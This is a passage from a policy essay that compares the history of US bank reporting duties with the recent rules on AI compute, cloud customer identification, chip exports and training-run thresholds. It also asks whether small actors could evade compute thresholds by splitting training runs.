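On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in a federal court in Oregon to restore the duty. According to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026), they argue that exempting more than 99.9% of the companies amounts to repealing the Act, which only Congress can do. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) adds that FinCEN did not properly consult the secretary of homeland security and the US attorney general, and announced the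 deletion of the records without asking for public comment. Those records might contain evidence of unsolved crimes.

The states want the court to stop the deletion while the case continues. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already started it. If the states win, American companies may have to report again.

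This is the strongest counter-example to the ratchet. The duty applied to tens of millions of companies, many of them one-person businesses, and the government dropped it within 15 months of introducing it. But Congress has not repealed the Act, so a later Treasury secretary could withdraw the exemption through a new rule. A ruling that the Act is unconstitutional would be harder to undo. More than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court in June 2026 to hear a case on that question, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). They argue that regulating companies is a matter for the states.

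Bisanz and colleagues point out that banks must still identify a company's owners when it opens an account. New York's own ownership-reporting law for limited liability companies had also taken effect by early 2026, though it covers less than its sponsors first intended (Pillsbury, 2026).

### A quarter of a million objections

The largest public protest against bank reporting concerned a rule that never took effect. On 7 December 1998, four federal bank regulators proposed that every bank set up a formal know-your-customer programme. Each bank would have had to identify its customers, determine where their money came from and which transactions were normal for them, monitor their accounts for unusual activity, and report anything that seemed suspicious.

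The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the four regulators, received 254,394 comments, of which only 105 were in favour (FDIC, *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance*, 1999). Most of the comments came from private citizens who considered the rule an invasion of privacy. Banks also objected, partly because of the cost and partly because customers might move to financial firms the rule did not cover. The Federal Reserve (1999) received more than 17,000 comments, also overwhelmingly opposed. The regulators withdrew the proposal in March 1999.

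Some members of Congress wanted to go further and scale back suspicious activity reports, which banks had been filing since 1996. Clinton administration officials were defending the existing system to reporters within minutes of the Know-Your-Customer proposal's withdrawal, according to American Banker's *As Know-Your-Customer Dies, Treasury Defends Existing Rules*. Congress considered various bills but passed none, so the protest stopped the new duty without weakening the existing one.

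Much of the rule rejected in 1999 later became law. *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* (Murphy, 2001), an analysis for Congress dated 31 August, describes several bills on international money laundering that were then pending. One would have let the Treasury demand extra records on dealings with foreign countries of concern. Another would have required closer checks on wealthy foreigners' private accounts. Less than two months later, after the September 11 attacks, Congress put versions of both into the Patriot Act, along with stricter identity checks on all new customers. Since 2018 banks have also had to establish what activity to expect from each customer and monitor accounts against it. No general rule requires them to find out where every customer's money came from, as the rejected rule would have.

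The attacks were the main reason for the change, but the ideas predated them. In 1998, the House of Representatives had passed a bill ordering the Treasury to write know-your-customer rules. Officials and legislators who still want a withdrawn proposal can try again when public opinion shifts.

### Two smaller thresholds that failed

In 2021 the Biden administration proposed that banks tell the tax agency how much money went into and out of customers' accounts each year. The reports would have given totals, not individual payments, but would have covered nearly every account with more than $600 in it or passing through it. Banks and Republican politicians campaigned against the plan. Its supporters raised the threshold to $10,000 and excluded wages, but Democrats still left it out of their main spending bill that autumn.

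A less publicized proposal from 2020 remained pending for six years. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed that banks keep records of cross-border transfers of $250 or more, instead of $3,000 or more. FinCEN also wanted to apply the $250 threshold to its Travel Rule, which requires a bank to pass certain details about a transfer to the next institution handling it. Both rules would have covered someone who sent $300 a month to her parents in Mexico.

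The agencies dropped these plans in November 2026 after receiving nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. EconoTimes reports objections that small institutions would face higher costs and that people sending money home might turn to services with less oversight. The agencies' stated reasons were the time that had passed and changes in cryptocurrency markets and law. They would have to consult the public again before trying anything similar. The $3,000 threshold, which dates from 1995, did not change, although some commenters wanted it raised to account for inflation.

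Both plans would have affected ordinary customers immediately and visibly, which made opposition easy to organise.

### A property rule that lasted less than a month

Courts can also remove a duty. In 2024 FinCEN adopted a nationwide rule, with no minimum price, requiring reports on most homes that companies or trusts acquired without a mortgage. According to Dinsmore's *Texas Federal Court Vacates Nationwide Real Estate Reporting Rule*, FinCEN delayed the rule until 1 March 2026, and a federal judge in Texas struck it down soon afterwards.

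A title company, which handles the paperwork when property changes hands, brought the case with lawyers from the Pacific Legal Foundation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent*. The judge held that the Bank Secrecy Act did not authorise FinCEN to demand these reports. This is harder to overcome than a missed consultation, because FinCEN can't fix it by repeating the process. But two other federal courts had recently rejected challenges to the same rule, as ALTA's *FinCEN’s Real Estate Reporting Rule Survives Two Court Challenges* (2026) reported that month, so other judges may well disagree.

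### Cash reports from $200 on the Mexican border

In March 2025, FinCEN lowered the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $200 in parts of Texas and California. It used a geographic targeting order, which temporarily imposes extra reporting on businesses in a particular area. Twelve days later, FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting their owners.

Congress created this power in 1988 because money launderers were keeping their transactions below $10,000. According to *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, officials first expected the Treasury to choose certain businesses in an area, from a few city blocks to a whole city, and send each one an order by registered or certified mail. The orders would be confidential so that criminals could not switch to branches that did not have to report. In one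 1991 case, the Treasury sent an order to a single money-transfer firm after an informant uncovered evidence of wrongdoing there.

The 2025 order was public and covered every money services business in 30 postal districts, together home to more than a million people. These businesses cash cheques, sell money orders and transfer money, often for people without bank accounts. The businesses had to report each cash transaction above $200 to FinCEN and record the customer's name, address and Social Security or taxpayer number. The aim was to stop drug cartels from laundering money.

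Esperanza Gomez Escobar runs one of these businesses, Novedades y Servicios, in San Diego. Many of her customers have low incomes, and a typical one might cash a pay cheque and then buy groceries across the street. The shop had never handled a cash transaction of more than $10,000, so it had never filed a currency transaction report, but the order covered at least 99% of its transactions. Gomez estimated that the reports would take at least 14 extra hours of work a day, in a shop that usually has one person on duty. Her lawyers said that even if software cut each report to four minutes, the paperwork would still take almost five extra hours a day.

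She also lost customers during the week the order applied to her. Of the people she explained it to in the shop, 50 to 60% took their business away. Some were afraid of ending up on a list of criminals. A similar shop five minutes' drive away was outside the area, and one customer told her that another business had phoned to invite him to switch.

A federal judge blocked the order across the San Diego region, first temporarily in April 2025 and then by preliminary injunction in May. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction by two votes to one on 13 July 2026, for three main reasons:

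1. The 1988 law lets FinCEN issue an order, which in American administrative law decides something about particular parties. The border order set a policy for a whole category of unnamed businesses, so it was probably a rule.
2. FinCEN must normally publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it. It had not done this.
3. FinCEN had apparently ignored what compliance would cost. The government relied on an internal memo that discussed the burden, but it was an unfinished draft dated "March XX", and the government's lawyers could not say whether anyone had used it.

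The dissenting judge thought that the shop had not yet shown the kind of irreparable harm that an injunction requires.

Neither court ruled on Gomez's argument that the order also violated the Fourth Amendment, because she was already likely to win on other grounds. That left open Justice Powell's 1974 question of how far the Treasury could extend cash reporting before it became unconstitutional. The Identity Project's *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026) criticizes the courts for considering only the rights of businesses and not those of the customers whose details went to FinCEN. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, FinCEN could still propose a $200 threshold as an ordinary regulation, consult the public and weigh the costs. The courts might then have to answer the constitutional question.

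FinCEN meanwhile kept replacing the order:

| In force from | Cash reports start at | Areas covered |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Just over $200 | Parts of Texas and California |
| September 2025 | $1,000 | Parts of Arizona and more of Texas added |
| March 2026 | $1,000 | Parts of New Mexico and more of Arizona added |
| September 2026 | $1,000 | Parts of Texas and New Mexico only |

The reporting threshold rose fivefold, which spared many small transactions, but the area covered grew until the Ninth Circuit ruled. FinCEN then dropped California and Arizona, both under that court's jurisdiction. The Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) calls this progress but accuses FinCEN of persisting wherever an appeals court has not yet stopped it. The Institute, a public-interest law firm, represents Gomez and several businesses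 in Texas. Trial courts there have blocked the reporting duty only for the businesses that sued, and the government has appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas.

The September order applies in eight counties until 1 March 2027 (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). A worker who cashes a $1,200 pay cheque in a covered part of El Paso may therefore appear in a federal database, while one in Dallas would not. By law each order can last no more than 180 days, but this does little to limit the power because the same officials can renew it, and by March these orders will have run one after another for almost two years.

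### Attempts to raise the $10,000 threshold

Nobody has yet raised the main threshold for cash reports, despite support from both parties. The Senate bill would raise it to $30,000, and would also raise some thresholds for suspicious activity reports, including one that would go from $5,000 to $10,000. For the woman who deposited $9,500 four times in a week, each deposit would then be far below the threshold for a cash report, although her bank could still report her if it suspected a crime.

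ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the American Bankers Association and 52 state associations supported this bill and a matching one in the House. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate banking committee, is a sponsor, but BillTrack50's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025) lists the bill as still in committee, where it has been since October 2025. A House committee has approved the matching bill with an amendment and sent it to the full House, according to Congress' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

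The Treasury could also raise the cash threshold without waiting for Congress. Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was considering this. He also suggested, according to PYMNTS, that the rules might take account of how long a bank has known its customer, which could spare people with long-standing accounts. The department has not yet made either change.

### Old duties have been trimmed but not repealed

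The table sorts the American cases by how long a duty had been in force, counting a duty as mature after five years.

| Stage | Duty | What happened | How lasting the change is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in force | Bank KYC rule, proposed 1998 | Regulators withdrew it in 1999 | Much of it became law from 2001 |
| Never in force | Tax reports on bank accounts, proposed 2021 | Democrats dropped it the same year | A later Congress could revive it |
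| Never in force | $250 threshold for cross-border transfers, proposed 2020 | Agencies withdrew it in 2026 | A new attempt needs a new consultation |
| Young | Company ownership reports, from 2024 | FinCEN exempted US companies in 2025 | The Act remains and states are suing |
| Young | Property reports, from March 2026 | A judge struck them down that month | Other courts had upheld the rule |
| Young | Border cash reports, from 2025 | Courts blocked them for some businesses | Reports from $1,000 continue in two states |
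| Mature | Cash reports above $10,000, from 1972 | Congress ordered exemptions in 1994 | The exemptions remain, as does the threshold |
| Mature | Structuring offence, from 1986 | The Supreme Court narrowed it in 1994 | Congress reversed this within a year |
| Mature | $3,000 identity rule, from 1988 | No cut | – |
| Mature | Suspicious activity reports, from 1996 | No cut | – |
| Mature | Bank checks on company owners, from 2018 | FinCEN suspended repeat checks in 2026 | A permanent rule is out for comment |

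None of the long-standing reporting duties has been repealed. The most lasting cut to one of them came in 1994, when Congress required exemptions for cash transactions with other banks and with government bodies, and let the Treasury exempt other business customers. By 2001, as Murphy explains, regulations allowed banks to exempt publicly traded companies and, under a separate procedure, some unlisted companies and businesses that paid their staff in cash. None of these exemptions covers a private individual who deposits cash from selling a car.

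The November 2026 proposal on ownership checks is also modest. Since 2018 a bank has had to identify and verify a company's owners every time the company opened an account. FinCEN suspended this requirement in February 2026 and now proposes to require the check only at the first account, when new facts cast doubt on the old information, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File*, presents this as the end of a form that banks complete more than five million times a year. That overstates the saving, because FinCEN's estimate of about 5.46 million covers all accounts that companies open, including first accounts, which would still require the check. FinCEN reached that figure by assuming that each of 14,554 institutions opens an average of 1.5 such accounts per working day.

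The proposal would also tighten some requirements, such as the rules on which identity numbers banks may accept from owners. EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026) described it as an expansion. Banks would ask the same company about its owners less often, but every company with an account would still have to name them.

Older reporting duties may be harder to cut because people come to depend on them. By the time anyone seriously proposed raising the cash threshold, police had used the reports for decades and told Congress's auditors that they would miss them. The ownership register had no comparable group of users because FinCEN had opened it to so few agencies. Repealing an older duty would also save banks less than stopping a new one, because they have already paid for the staff and software it requires.

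Another possible explanation is that duties with weak legal foundations or little value to investigators fail early, so the old ones still in force are those that were stronger to begin with. Eleven cases are too few to distinguish between the two explanations. Most of the recent cuts also happened under one administration that had promised to reduce regulation, and its successor may have other priorities.

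### Who brought the reversals about

Businesses that had to do the paperwork organised most of the successful opposition. A small-business lobby fought the ownership register, a title company defeated the property rule, and money services businesses sued over the border orders. Banks have campaigned for higher thresholds and welcomed the end of repeat ownership checks. The main exception is the protest of 1999, when most of the opponents were private citizens, though banks also sided with them.

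American law favours this pattern. A shop can show a judge the hours and customers it loses because of a reporting duty. Its customers have a weaker case after *Miller*, and they may never learn that a business has reported them as suspicious.

When a reporting duty is expensive, businesses share their customers' interest in limiting it, as at Novedades. That can change once software makes reporting cheap, or when a business can avoid trouble by reporting more people than it needs to. A bank then has little reason to spend money fighting for its customers' privacy. The ownership exemption and the border orders, issued in the same month, show how uneven the results can be. Owners of American companies had national lobby groups and sympathetic officials in many states, and FinCEN released nearly all of them from reporting. People who cash pay cheques near the border had no comparable lobby,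 and FinCEN stopped requiring reports on them mainly where a court forced it to.

Cloud providers would probably oppose an expensive compute rule effectively, since they are few, rich and able to show what it costs them. Hobbyists and small companies that rent chips would benefit from that opposition as long as checking them cost the providers money. If providers could report small customers automatically from billing records, those customers would need another defender or a limit written into the law. A president can cancel a compute rule that rests only on an executive order, as President Trump did with the 2023 order on AI, but a later president can issue another.

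## Which way rules on compute have moved since 2021

The bank duties that have proved hardest to cut had been in force for at least five years, and no rule on AI compute is that old. The oldest attempt to identify people who rent computers, which had nothing to do with AI, dates from January 2021.

### From foreign hackers to AI training

President Trump signed that order on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. It targeted foreign hackers who rent an American server, attack from it and move to another before investigators can get the records. The White House told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify foreign customers and record each customer's name, address, national identity number, payment details, email address and telephone number, along with the IP address and time of each log-in to manage the account. The order covered individuals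 as well as companies and set no minimum amount of compute.

Commerce asked for comments that September and received 21, while the 1998 bank know-your-customer rule drew a quarter of a million. Before the department proposed a rule, President Biden added a second purpose. His October 2023 order told the department to require cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that might help hackers. The order also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and owners of the largest chip clusters to report the clusters' locations.

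In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have required providers to carry out identity checks and report on AI training (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). If a web-design firm in Ohio opened an account, for example, the provider would collect the firm's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and identify anyone who controlled the firm or owned at least 25% of it. The provider could stop there if all of these people were American, but if one owner was a Canadian living in Toronto, it would have to verify her identity.

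Much of this came from banking. American banks also run a "customer identification program", and the 25% share matches FinCEN's rule on company owners. The department also asked whether providers should send it "red flags", meaning signs of possible hacking. These would have been much like suspicious activity reports. It had already dropped the national identity number from the 2021 list after comments persuaded it that checking the numbers would be too burdensome.

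The broad definition of cloud services included companies that store copies of web pages close to their readers, proxy services, and services that look up the numerical address for a web address. It excluded companies that only register web addresses. American resellers of server space would have had the same duties as the providers they bought it from.

The department's proposal would have let the commerce secretary widen or narrow the reporting requirement for AI training. The secretary would decide which technical features made a model reportable, possibly including a compute threshold, and could revise that decision by publishing a new one. The department did not propose a specific number of FLOP, and a secretary could apparently have lowered any threshold without another consultation.

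Besides catching hackers as they worked, the rule was meant to make it easier for law enforcement to request customers' records, according to the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*. Penalties would have been heavy, because the department relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A wilful violation of that law can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, which is four times the basic maximum sentence for structuring.

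i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure firms, joined the Consumer Choice Center in objecting. It told the department that the rule would probably harm users who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information.

The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for requiring reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on Trump's 2021 order, which he left in place, but no final rule appears to have followed. The department could still issue one, so the best comparison is the bank rule withdrawn in 1999, much of which later became law.

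### Thresholds for developers

Biden's revoked order was also the only federal measure that required developers to report large training runs. California has since put a similar duty into state law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

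Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, this law does not require cloud providers to identify their largest customers. Its heavier duties also depend on a revenue test, so a small company does not become subject to them just because chips get cheaper.

The European Union's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears to be unchanged as of December 2026, and most of the pressure has been to raise it. The AI Act also has a lower tier of duties, which requires developers of any general-purpose model to document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission treated 10^23 FLOP as the usual sign that a model that generates text, speech, images or video belongs in this tier. That figure is its only revision so far, up from the 10^22 it had suggested in a working paper that April.

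Training a model with 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Because the Act's definition of a provider includes natural persons, an individual who spent that much and put the resulting model on the European market could have legal duties, though someone training a model for private use would not. This is the lowest general compute threshold now in force, far below the much-debated 10^25 FLOP. Developers also have much lighter duties at this threshold, and the state receives a description of the model rather than a record of a customer.

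The most recent American commitments concern developers too. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips, but the commitments cover how each company controls its own work, not whom it sells to.

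In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and for a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would be much more intrusive for a handful of companies than anything in force in the United States, but they would not require cloud providers to identify anyone.

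### Rented chips in third countries

Rules on chips have changed more often than rules on developers, and evasion explains many of the changes. The Biden administration's last and broadest attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, sorted countries into three groups. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule capped chip sales to most countries and, for the first time, restricted exports of the trained values that make up a leading AI model.

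The Trump administration dropped the Biden-era AI export rule in May 2025 but remained concerned about who used American chips. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the Commerce Department planned at the same time to warn companies about letting American chips train Chinese models and to advise them on how to spot diversion. Another rule from January 2025 remained in place, which the law firm Miller & Chevalier describes as requiring more reports from the companies that manufacture and package chips, with a know-your-customer form for vetting the firms that design them.

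Until January 2026 the department refused nearly all applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to China. It then agreed to consider them case by case, but required more information in return. Under the notice on GovInfo, the buyer must run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks on anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the seller must give the department a list of remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The notice does not limit that list to companies, so a Chinese researcher who rents time on such a chip might appear on it.

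Two months later, the Commerce Department withdrew a much broader draft rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world.

In November 2026 the bureau issued an interim final rule on remote access to computing power, the change that most resembles the history of bank reporting. The bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and had repeated this in 2014, according to a note by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. Egan and Heim had pointed out this kind of gap in 2023.

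The new rule narrows it. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop people from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It also says that the Treasury, the department responsible for American bank reporting, wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

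The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 16,000:

**12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s**

At Scher and colleagues' price, that many chips would cost about $23 million. At half utilisation, they would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about ten months. So the rule is aimed at customers who could train a serious model, which takes far more computing power than hobbyists use.

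Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, explains that an operator has to add together linked data centres that share work. Otherwise it could provide 500 chips from each of two buildings and stay below the threshold at both. American banks have had to add up a customer's cash across branches since 1987 for the same reason. In both cases the authority responded to splitting by changing how it counted, and kept the threshold the same.

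The rule also requires the operator to carry out "robust due diligence" on its customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the embargoed countries, according to a passage quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Unlike the bank rule, the passage mentions no minimum ownership share. These checks will identify some individuals, but as owners of companies that rent hundreds of chips.

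The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department thinks these countries carry a high risk of diversion. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on trained models. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the department did not have to take comments before the rule took effect.

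The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from public consultation, so a compute rule made under it lacks a safeguard that applies to bank reporting. A San Diego shop got FinCEN's border cash order blocked partly because FinCEN had not consulted the public. Officials can also withdraw export rules as quickly as they make them, and have done so several times since 2025.

### Bills before Congress

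Three bills would go further, in different directions. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would add an explicit power over rented computing to export-control law. So far, the bureau has relied on its own reading of older powers.

The Chip Security Act would require some way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted, such as a signal that reveals roughly where a chip is or a visit by an auditor. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a House committee approved a version in March 2026, and in mid-November negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, thinks the bill is too weak. Her main objection, a sensible one, is that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the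 chips first.

This bill has no minimum number of chips, so it could apply to a buyer abroad who owned a single advanced chip. The version Rehman quotes applies only to exports, so it would not cover an American who bought the same chip at home. If manufacturers put the location feature in every chip because making two versions costs more, it would be possible to locate American owners even though no law required it. A later law could then use the feature at little cost, as with Volokh's street cameras.

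The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, concerns customers most directly. It would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse of their services, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors want to stop Chinese companies from renting access to chips they cannot buy. The reports would be voluntary, unlike the compulsory ones in the 2024 proposal, but they would depend on suspicion rather than size, and in banking, reporting based on suspicion brought small deposits under observation.

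### What the state may learn from a cloud provider

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 gives cloud customers somewhat better protection than bank customers have had since *Miller*. It generally forbids companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services" to hand customers' records to the government on their own initiative. There are exceptions, such as emergencies that threaten someone's life, and the Cloud Security Act would presumably add another.

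The 1986 law lets officials use a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, to get a customer's name, address, payment details, temporary internet addresses, and the times and types of service used. They do not have to tell the customer. The 2024 proposal covered a very similar list, so it would have changed what providers had to collect and verify more than what investigators could ask for.

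To get more detailed records of use, investigators need a court order and must show specific grounds to think the records matter to a criminal investigation. The customer's own files, such as code, training data or a finished model, have stronger protection. Investigators have generally obtained a warrant for such files since a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment protects stored emails.

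The Constitution might also protect some records of use. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that police need a warrant for a week or more of records showing where someone's mobile phone has been, even though the phone company holds them. The majority thought these records revealed far more about a person's life than the cheques in *Miller*, and it did not overturn *Miller*. A monthly total of chip-hours looks much more like a cheque. A log of every program a person ran on a rented machine over several months would be closer to the phone records, and a court might protect it.

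American law limits what officials can learn about a computation more strictly than how many people they can collect reports on. A law that made providers report only how many FLOP their largest customers used would therefore face little constitutional difficulty. Congress could probably extend it to small customers too, as long as the reports contained only names and totals.

### Retreat at the bottom, growth abroad

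| Measure | Whose records or conduct | Smallest case it reaches | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity rule, proposed 2024 | All cloud customers | A free trial | No final rule appears to have followed |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Developers and cluster owners | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, full duties | Developers | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
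| EU AI Act, basic duties | Developers | About 10^23 FLOP | In force |
| California's law, 2025 | Developers | 10^26 FLOP | In force |
| White House accord, 2026 | Companies that signed | Set by name, not size | Voluntary |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | Companies that rent chips abroad | About 750 H100s | In force, open for comment |
| Chip Security Act | Foreign owners of American chips | One advanced chip | In negotiation in mid-November |
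| Cloud Security Act | Customers whom a provider suspects | Depends on suspicion | Introduced in June 2026 |

None of these thresholds has been lowered. The federal one no longer exists, and California adopted the same figure. Officials have set new, lower thresholds for narrower duties, much like the $3,000 threshold for money orders in banking.

More kinds of business have duties under compute rules than in 2021. Chip manufacturers must vet designers, and data centres in countries like Malaysia must investigate their customers. The rules also serve more purposes. Identity checks on cloud customers began as a measure against hackers and within three years had become a way to find out who was training AI. Since then the main concern has become keeping computing power from Chinese companies. Each addition came from a change in technology or foreign policy, and the last was also a response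 to evasion.

The measure that would have recorded the most private individuals never took effect. The individuals now covered are mostly foreigners or company owners, apart from the rare person who spends tens of thousands of dollars on a model for the European market. Since 2021, the rules have generally shifted away from American cloud customers as a whole and towards foreign companies and the largest developers.

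This fits the critics' account in one respect, because when Chinese companies avoided a rule, the American government extended its controls to reach them. But it extended them to other countries and other intermediaries rather than to smaller users, since the companies wanted thousands of chips and had no reason to operate on a smaller scale. That may reflect the purpose of export controls more than the nature of compute, as a government worried about a dangerous model that anyone could train would be targeting different people.

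Five years is also a very short time in which to judge whether oversight will widen. By 1975, five years after Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, nobody had lowered the reporting threshold, the Treasury had relaxed a rule on copying cheques, and banks mostly ignored their duties under the Act. An observer could reasonably have concluded that the critics were wrong. The first serious penalty did not come until 1985, the structuring offence until 1986, and suspicious activity reports until 1996.

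## Whether small actors could evade compute rules as small depositors evaded bank reports

American banks began examining small deposits because customers could easily split large ones. If AI developers could split training runs as easily, a government enforcing a compute threshold would have a similar reason to look at small users. But chips differ from cash in several ways, most of which make splitting harder.

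### Splitting $100,000 and splitting a training run

Suppose a depositor splits $100,000 in cash into eleven deposits of about $9,090 to avoid a report. She has committed the crime of structuring, but she still has the whole $100,000 and only had to make some extra trips to the bank.

Now suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in a country that monitors every cluster larger than 16 H100s, as Scher and colleagues propose. Sixteen H100s perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at half utilisation. To finish within a year, the developer would need:

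**10^26 ÷ (2.5 × 10^23) = 400 clusters**

That is 6,400 chips, which would cost $200 million at $500,000 a cluster. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take 40 clusters, costing $20 million.

Both figures are calculated as if splitting wasted nothing, which is true of cash but not of training. Chips that train one model must repeatedly combine their results, and distance slows this down. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates that the simplest method would take 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion parameters over typical home internet connections. Newer methods need far less communication and have removed most of that delay, but the model still learns less from the same amount of computation. Splitting a run across eight sites instead of one has the same effect as dividing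 its compute by 1.5. Epoch AI projects that a run on 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a run on one.

On the same curve, training across 400 sites would need about three times as much computation. The developer could keep the 400 clusters and wait three years, but by then other companies' models would probably be much better. Buying more clusters would save time, but each added site would make the run less efficient. The extra chips would make up for that loss at about 1,700 clusters, with 27,000 chips costing $850 million in total. This is a rough projection from tests on far fewer sites, and better methods could lower these figures.

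| Property | Cash | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Divisibility | Down to a few cents | Down to one chip, at about $30,000 |
| Value lost by splitting | None | A third of the compute with 8 sites, perhaps five-sixths with 10,000 |
| Anonymity | Nobody records who holds a banknote | Sellers record the first buyer, but resale can break the trail |
| Holders | Almost everyone | Mostly companies, with about a dozen able to train leading models |
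| Suppliers | Thousands of banks pay it out | A few factories make nearly all advanced chips |
| Physical traces | $100,000 fits in a small bag | Large clusters need buildings, power and cables, but 16 chips need little |

The table's figure of a dozen companies comes from the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who spoke to Transformer for *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They expect that even if training moves to many smaller data centres, the same few companies will own them. Similarly, Barnett notes that only a handful of firms supply the fast memory in AI chips and the machines that print the circuits.

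Two of the properties offer only limited reassurance. A cluster of 16 chips is hard to see from outside, so physical traces help mainly against large sites. By Epoch AI's count, the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The 6,400 chips in the example are 0.04% of that, so nobody would notice them missing from the total.

### Distributed and decentralised training

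Splitting a training run, like splitting a cash deposit, counts as structuring only if the purpose is to avoid a rule. Most developers who train across several sites today do so to get enough electricity. One site may not have enough power for the largest runs, which used more than 100 megawatts in 2025, about as much as 80,000 households.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policymakers confuse two ways of splitting up a model's training. In distributed training, one organisation trains a model across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many people or organisations contribute chips over the internet, and no central body controls the work.

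Distributed training mostly helps companies that are already large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run using 10 gigawatts at a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, and predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt data centres before they try it. A company that could afford this would be easy to identify. Splitting the run could hide the total computation from a cloud provider that hosted only part of it, but would not exempt the developer, because the European and Californian thresholds apply to all the computation that goes into a model, wherever the chips are.

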